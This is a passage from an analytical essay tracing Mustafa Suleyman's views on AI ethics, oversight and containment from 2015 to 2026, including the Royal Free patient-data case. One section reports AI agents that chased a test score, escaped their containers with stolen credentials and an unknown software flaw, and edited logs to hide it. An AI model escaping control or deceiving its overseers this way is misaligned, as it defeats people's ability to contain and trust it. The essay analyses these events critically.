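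The sociologist Mona Sloane objected to this approach in July 2018 and named DeepMind's unit as an example of it. In *Making artificial intelligence socially just*, she argued that people can discuss "ethics" and "bias" without acknowledging the unequal power and past discrimination that make data biased. For instance, an engineer might correct a skewed data set but not the policing that skewed it. She also wanted people to consider the burdens of producing AI, including working conditions in hardware factories and environmental damage. She asked for a larger role for social scientists and for regulation by an impartial body.

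Suleyman does not appear to have answered her, but his texts agree with much of her case. He had written about race, class and gender, and in the *Financial Times* he said that good outcomes depend on "far more than algorithms and data". In the title of his Exponential View piece he demanded a fair society, much as she might have. He said much less about power. More diverse hiring changes who builds a system, but the same owners still decide what to build, and he did not discuss the factories. The binding principles and representative oversight in his United Nations speech come closest to the regulation she wanted, but they are missing from the essay he published two months after her article.

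### Patient records at the Royal Free

DeepMind's healthcare work tested these ideas because it gave the company access to sensitive information about people who had no say in it. The work began in July 2015, a month after Suleyman's London talk, when clinicians from the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, approached DeepMind. The company worked with them on Streams, a phone app that checks test results for signs of acute kidney injury and alerts the right doctor or nurse. Under an agreement of 30 September 2015, the trust supplied five years of records covering about 1.6 million patients.

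*New Scientist* revealed in 2016 that patients had not given proper consent. medConfidential, a group that campaigns for medical privacy, complained to regulators that June. In *Google DeepMind deal with the Royal Free Hospital broke the law*, the group recalled that DeepMind had repeatedly insisted its work was lawful. In February 2017 the National Data Guardian, who advises the British government on health data, said that copying records to develop the app had an "inappropriate legal basis".

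The UK Information Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, ruled on 3 July 2017 that the hospital had failed to comply with the Data Protection Act. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Google DeepMind trial failed to comply with data protection law* (2017), a law firm's note on the case, reports that the hospital breached at least four of the Act's eight principles. The hospital had not properly told patients how their records would be used, so they could not object. It also had not shown that the app's testers needed as many as 1.6 million records, according to Inside Privacy's *UK hospital DeepMind trial failed to comply with UK data protection law*. Denham did not fine the hospital and let it keep using Streams, but she required it to establish a legal basis for the project, explain how it would protect confidentiality in future trials, assess the effects on privacy and commission an outside audit.

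The finding was against the hospital alone. In law, the hospital controlled the data and DeepMind only processed it on the hospital's behalf, a distinction that A&O Shearman's *ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data* emphasises. Suleyman could have relied on that distinction, but he and Dominic King, DeepMind Health's clinical lead, admitted mistakes in a response published the same day, *The Information Commissioner, the Royal Free, and what we’ve learned* (Suleyman and King, 2017). Naughton (2017), in *Corporate candour and public sector cant*, called it "contrite" and quoted their admission that in their hurry for quick results they had "underestimated the complexity of the NHS". They also admitted thinking of Streams as a tool for clinicians, when it should have been accountable to patients and the public too.

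This response is better evidence of Suleyman's sincerity about accountability than any of his essays, because he accepted blame that the regulator had not assigned. But it came nearly two years after the agreement, and only after pressure from journalists, campaigners and officials.

The case also shows a gap in the advice Suleyman gave in Paris the following year. Denham's main findings concerned the safety testing of Streams before clinicians began to use it. Companies that test thoroughly before release, as he recommended, can still wrong the people whose records they test on. His sandboxes would solve this problem only if they contained invented records or data that patients had agreed to share.

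medConfidential took the case to the Partnership on AI in October 2017. In its submission, medConfidential (2017) objected that many public statements had described the project as involving no AI, although the NHS's research regulator had listed a study using machine learning to predict when kidney patients would get worse. The Partnership had no obvious means of judging a complaint about one of its own founders.

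The hospital's audit was ready two days after Suleyman's speech to the United Nations. *Royal Free London publishes findings of legal audit in use of Streams* (King, 2018) listed three recommendations that concerned DeepMind, and the company agreed to help end an old memorandum about further services for the hospital. That August, Denham's office, the ICO (2018), asked the National Data Guardian for her opinion on how the auditors had treated the duty of confidentiality. The ICO had understood that her view "might be quite different".

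### The Independent Review Panel

When DeepMind founded its health division in February 2016, it also announced a panel of nine outside reviewers, including Richard Horton, the editor of *The Lancet*, and Julian Huppert, a former member of Parliament. The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017) published its first annual report in the same week as the Commissioner's ruling. With named members and public reports, the panel was far more open than Google's secret ethics board. It was the closest thing to outside oversight in the part of DeepMind that Suleyman ran.

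In their second report, in June 2018, the independent reviewers warned that DeepMind Health might gain too much monopoly power over the health service, and pressed the company to be clearer about its business model and its links with Google. That November DeepMind announced that the Streams team would move to Google, and it closed the panel, explaining that a body designed for a British project was unlikely to suit a global one. That may be true, and there is no evidence that DeepMind closed the panel because of the criticism. But the reviewers lost their position just as Google, whose role they had questioned, took over the work.

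Two months earlier, Suleyman had written in *The Economist* that institutions must "guarantee ethical outcomes from those in power". A panel cannot guarantee such outcomes if a company can close it during a reorganisation. No known essay or speech by Suleyman on these subjects dates from 2019, his last year at DeepMind.

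## The early statements compared with his later case for containment

Suleyman left Google in 2022 and founded Inflection AI, a chatbot company, with Reid Hoffman. In September 2023 he published *The Coming Wave*, written with the publisher Michael Bhaskar, and gave interviews to promote it.

### The argument of *The Coming Wave*

In *The Coming Wave*, Suleyman and Bhaskar argue that almost every important invention in history has become cheaper and easier to use, and has then spread. They expect AI and synthetic biology, the engineering of living things, to spread faster than anything before, because countries compete for them, companies can profit from them and researchers share their results openly. They define containment as the ability to monitor, curtail, control and, if necessary, close down a technology. Suleyman told the radio programme Marketplace (2023) that people should always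 be able to slow or even stop a technology.

Past attempts to contain technology rarely lasted. P2P Foundation's *Technological Containment*, which paraphrases the book, lists resistance to the printing press, the crossbow and the flying shuttle used in weaving, as well as efforts by Japanese shoguns and a Chinese emperor to keep out foreign inventions. Suleyman told the consultancy Roland Berger, in an interview for its *AI and society*, that containment "looks almost impossible".

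Suleyman insists that containment must work anyway, because he sees the alternatives as disastrous. If dangerous tools spread freely, a few people could start a pandemic or launch a devastating cyberattack. If governments prevent this by watching everyone, they may create a permanent surveillance state. He also doesn't think societies can give up the technology, because they need it for problems such as climate change and because stagnant societies tend to collapse.

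The history is weaker evidence than it looks. A survey of important inventions will find few cases of successful containment, because an invention that people held back would never have become important. Suleyman's claim that containment must be possible expresses a need, and he admits that nobody yet has a plan for it. In June 2015 he had drawn a more hopeful lesson from nuclear weapons and genetic engineering, whereas the book treats nuclear weapons as only a partial exception to the rule that technology spreads.

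In the opening chapter of *The Coming Wave*, Suleyman applies the phrase "existential threat" to nation-states, and the book is not mainly about machines turning on people. In a later chapter he calls the debate about when the singularity will arrive a red herring, and complains of meetings where he tried to discuss privacy or autonomous weapons and had to answer questions about consciousness instead. But like researchers on existential risk, he also argues that even a slim chance of catastrophe needs urgent attention. His priorities also shifted between 2015, when he complained that talk of extinction distracted people from ethics, and 2023, when he wrote that without containment, discussion of a technology's ethical shortcomings is "inconsequential".

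### His account of the DeepMind years

Suleyman writes that he had made this case for a decade "behind closed doors". A few years after founding DeepMind, he showed slides on the dangers of AI to a dozen technology leaders on the American West Coast. He warned of invasions of privacy, misinformation, cyberweapons and mass unemployment, then showed a picture of an angry mob from *The Simpsons* and told them, "The pitchforks are coming." They were unmoved, a reaction he calls "pessimism aversion", the tendency to look away from frightening conclusions.

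None of the dangers he lists from those slides depends on a machine escaping human control. The story therefore supports his claim that he worried privately about AI's effects on society, but it doesn't show that he shared Legg's fear of superintelligence.

Suleyman did not always speak up about the risks, either. Shortly before the COVID-19 pandemic, he attended a university seminar where a professor argued that a single person could probably already kill a billion people with an engineered pathogen. The others raised objections, but Suleyman stayed silent and joined in the small talk at dinner that evening. He admits that he was stuck in pessimism aversion "for too long", which is hard to reconcile with the "weirdo in the corner" he described to 80,000 Hours the same month.

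In that interview he also explained why his attempts at outside oversight had failed. He had spent two years working towards the advisory council that Google announced in March 2019. Although the council had no legal power to block a technology, it collapsed within about a week, after protests over one member's past remarks about gay and transgender people. Suleyman said Alphabet then got "cold feet" about making DeepMind a separate company with a duty to consider the public. The council's collapse may have contributed, but Alphabet kept negotiating for two more years.

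Suleyman later told Mallaby that the governance talks had been futile, so it is not surprising that by 2023 he was asking governments to do what company boards had not.

### The interviews of September 2023

Suleyman repeated his best-known complaint even after writing the book. Confino (2023), in *AI's existential threat is a 'completely bonkers distraction'*, reports that he used that phrase to describe "the existential-risk stuff" in an interview with *MIT Technology Review*. He wanted people to talk instead about privacy, bias, facial recognition and online moderation. In the same interview he called for limits on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI rewrites its own code, and suggested that it might need a licence, as work with anthrax does. Axios described him that month as campaigning for governments to license powerful AI to ensure humanity's survival.

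Suleyman called the danger of an AI catastrophe a distraction, but he was also asking for legal limits on self-improvement, which the argument for such a catastrophe depends on.

In a fuller explanation to 80,000 Hours, Suleyman said that people could already misuse AI, but that a model running out of control was perhaps ten years away. He saw a "nontrivial percentage" chance of some kind of existential threat within that decade. He called talk of superintelligence in 2015, 2018 and even 2020 "premature" and said it had put off policymakers, some of whom had barely heard of AGI but knew about the imaginary machine that turns everything into paperclips. When the interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pressed him on misalignment, Suleyman replied that he had been discussing "the tactics of talking about these things publicly", and that ten times as many people should work on the problem.

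Tactics don't fully explain what he said in that hour. He also rejected the idea that a model might get out of its box and deceive people, calling it the wrong metaphor as well as a distraction. He thought training a much larger model was safe as long as the model could not act autonomously or improve itself.

His confidence in regulation also varied with the setting. He told *MIT Technology Review* that "we're totally going to be able to regulate it", but the opening chapter of his book is called "Containment Is Not Possible". *AI can be an extraordinary force for good* takes a position between the two, arguing that regulation is hard and will almost certainly leave gaps and fall short of containment. The interview alone makes him seem far more optimistic than he was.

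### Humanist superintelligence

In 2023 Suleyman said that Inflection was not trying to build a superintelligence. He joined Microsoft in March 2024, and in November 2025 he announced a team to build one. Goldman and Kahn explain in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’* (2025) that the company's deal with OpenAI had restricted what he could do.

In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) called the goal "humanist superintelligence", meaning very capable AI that serves people, stays under their control, has limited autonomy and mostly works within particular fields, such as medicine. He wanted developers to avoid harm first and accelerate afterwards.

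The same essay contains his clearest break with what he said in 2015. He asked how anyone could guarantee the safety of a system designed to keep getting smarter than people, and wrote that no developer, safety researcher or policy expert he had met had "a reassuring answer". Because such a system could keep improving itself, every laboratory and government would have to keep it under control indefinitely. More than a decade earlier, Suleyman was comparing AI to a washing machine when Tallinn and Bostrom had already raised this problem.

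He defined containment as securing and controlling a system, and described alignment as making it "care" enough about people not to harm them. In early 2026 he argued that containment must come first, because people cannot steer something they cannot control. Putting containment first is a sensible precaution, since developers have no dependable way to check what a model values, and limits on what it can reach give some protection if its training has gone wrong. But a more capable system will be better at finding gaps in those limits, and if it finds one, people's safety will depend on its values.

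Humanist superintelligence is meant to reduce this difficulty by keeping each system narrow. That is plausible for medical diagnosis, but less plausible for another product in the essay, a companion that would help everyone learn, get things done and feel supported, because that sounds like a general-purpose assistant.

### Escaped agents and model welfare

*A warning about 'model welfare'* (Suleyman, 16 September 2026) describes a recent incident in which AI agents escaped. Operators had told roughly 1,200 agents, each supposedly sealed in its own container, to maximise their score on a test. The agents built a shared message board, broke out onto the internet using stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, and edited their logs to hide what they had done. Suleyman wrote that they could "coordinate, deceive, escape, and self-sacrifice".

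Three years earlier, Suleyman had dismissed talk of models that escape and deceive, but he had named autonomy as a capability to watch, and these agents were autonomous. He was more wrong about timing, as he had expected it to take roughly ten years for such behaviour to become a serious concern. The agents were pursuing an ordinary goal, as was the self-driving car in Tallinn's story.

Suleyman used the incident to argue against "model welfare", the practice of taking an AI's possible interests into account. He was criticising Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic had published a document describing Claude's intended values and character, which said the company was unsure whether Claude was a moral patient, meaning a being whose interests matter for their own sake. Suleyman objected that Anthropic trains Claude on this document, so Claude is repeating its training when it expresses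 uncertainty about its moral status. He also thought that consciousness is probably biological. His main worry was that it "may well be impossible" to control a system that believes it has rights.

Suleyman is right that a model's trained statements about itself are poor evidence that it has an inner life, but they are equally poor evidence that it lacks one. He states flatly that AIs are not conscious, then concedes that the science is unsettled. His argument about control is still conjecture, because the agents broke out in pursuit of a test score, and he could only ask readers to imagine how much worse it would have been if they had also believed they had rights.

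Suleyman's opposition to machine rights is one of his most consistent positions. In 2015 he found it preposterous to spend time on the subject. Willison (2025) quotes his August 2025 warning that AI must not claim to suffer or to wish to live autonomously. By September 2026 he had changed his mind about whether the question deserved attention, and thought it needed "urgent public debate". He also warned against creating a "synthetic species", although in a 2024 TED talk he had suggested that people think of AI as something like a new digital species. EconoTimes' *Microsoft's Suleyman Says Claude Welfare Training Could Make Model Harder to Control* (2026) reported in December that he would oppose any similar welfare measures at Microsoft for as long as he held his job.

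On 27 November 2026 Suleyman published *AI Containment: 10 practical steps*. He wanted to make containment an engineering discipline "rather than rhetoric". He argued that agents had started "testing the walls" that year, so developers needed to be able to prove that their limits held.

### Positions from 2015 to 2026

| Question | 2015 | 2018 | 2023 | 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can people assume they will keep control? | Yes, AI is a tool | Yes, predictions of AI destroying humanity are "far-fetched" | For about ten years, if developers limit autonomy and self-improvement | No, nobody can yet guarantee it |
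| Which harms come first? | "Core ethics and safety issues", not spelled out | Inequality, bias, surveillance, autonomous weapons | Misuse, privacy, bias | Loss of control, AI that seems conscious |
| Who should act? | AI companies, with outside advice | Companies, activists and governments | Governments above all | Every laboratory and government |
| Should development slow down? | Yes, if people fear losing control | Test products before release and ban autonomous weapons | Not yet, but restrict self-improvement | Avoid harm before accelerating, and stop any system that might escape |
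| Could machines have rights? | "Preposterous" to spend time on it | No known statement; he asked for digital rights for people | No known statement | No, and training them to expect rights is dangerous |

### Forecasts about jobs

Suleyman revised his forecasts about jobs even more sharply. In October 2016 he said publicly that large-scale replacement of workers was many decades away. Yet he had told the technology leaders at his private presentation that AI would replace "intellectual manual labor" over the next few decades, and might take the new jobs as well. The two forecasts are close in timing, but he tried to frighten the technology leaders while reassuring the public.

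In January 2024 he told CNBC at Davos that AI would make workers more productive for the next couple of decades, but that in the long run it was fundamentally a replacement for labour. In February 2026 he told the *Financial Times* that AI would fully automate most tasks in office jobs such as law and accounting within 12 to 18 months, or by August 2027 at the latest. His timeline had shortened from decades to at most a year and a half in about two years. He had a commercial reason to sound confident, since Microsoft sells AI to offices.

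### Explanations for the change

Much of the evidence suggests that Suleyman changed his mind as AI advanced, but later than *The Coming Wave*, which is commonly assumed to mark the change. He was still calling existential risk a distraction when the book came out. His doubts about whether anyone could control a superintelligence became prominent in November 2025, in an essay where he described the arrival of "thinking and reasoning models" as a turning point. The timelines in his forecasts about jobs shortened over much the same period.

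Suleyman may have been worried all along but unable to say so as a Google executive. His private slides on unemployment and his work on oversight boards support this explanation. But he used the word "distraction" again in 2023, after he had left Google and when he had a commercial reason to sound alarmed, because he was selling a book about the dangers of AI. The private warnings he recalls also concern misuse, jobs and power more than runaway machines, and most of the evidence for them is his own later testimony.

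Suleyman's own explanation is closer to saying that his view stayed the same while the danger grew. He worried about autonomous weapons in 2018 and engineered pathogens in 2023, and in both years he cared more about what people might do with technology than about what machines might do on their own. He had also said in 2015 that people should slow down if they feared losing control. However, "far-fetched" and "the wrong metaphor" are objections to the idea of runaway AI, which go further than saying it was too early to discuss.

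The best explanation is that Suleyman has consistently given priority to the dangers he expects soonest, and after 2023 he came to expect loss of control much sooner. His position at Google may explain why he sounded so relaxed about jobs in public, but it explains little else. Wiblin pointed out a serious weakness in this way of setting priorities. Ten years may not be long enough to solve a problem as hard as misalignment, so people who wait until the danger is close could start too late.

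### Containment and the job at Microsoft

Critics have asked how Suleyman can argue for containing AI while building it. Several listeners sent 80,000 Hours a version of this question in 2023, when Inflection was assembling one of the world's largest AI supercomputers and planned to train models up to 100 times larger than the leading ones of the day. Suleyman answered that other companies would build such models whether or not he took part, and that people who work at the frontier can do more for safety. He admitted that his call to restrict future free, open-source models was "a bit of a total conflict of interest", because he had raised a great deal of money to build their competitors.

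The objection is stronger now that he works for Microsoft, which has far more money than Inflection had and is openly pursuing superintelligence. Every company in the race could also give the same answer he does. If they all rely on it, none slows down, and the incentives he describes in *The Coming Wave* remain.

Suleyman has since made a firmer promise. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Pledges to Create ‘Human Aligned’ Super Intelligence* (2025) reports that he said Microsoft would stop developing any system that might "run away from us", and that he called this a novel position in the industry. This promise depends on who decides that the danger has arrived. In his essay on humanist superintelligence, he asked how certain people could be that they would not lose control, and "who makes that assessment?" He welcomed oversight in general terms but did not name anyone with the power to stop Microsoft.
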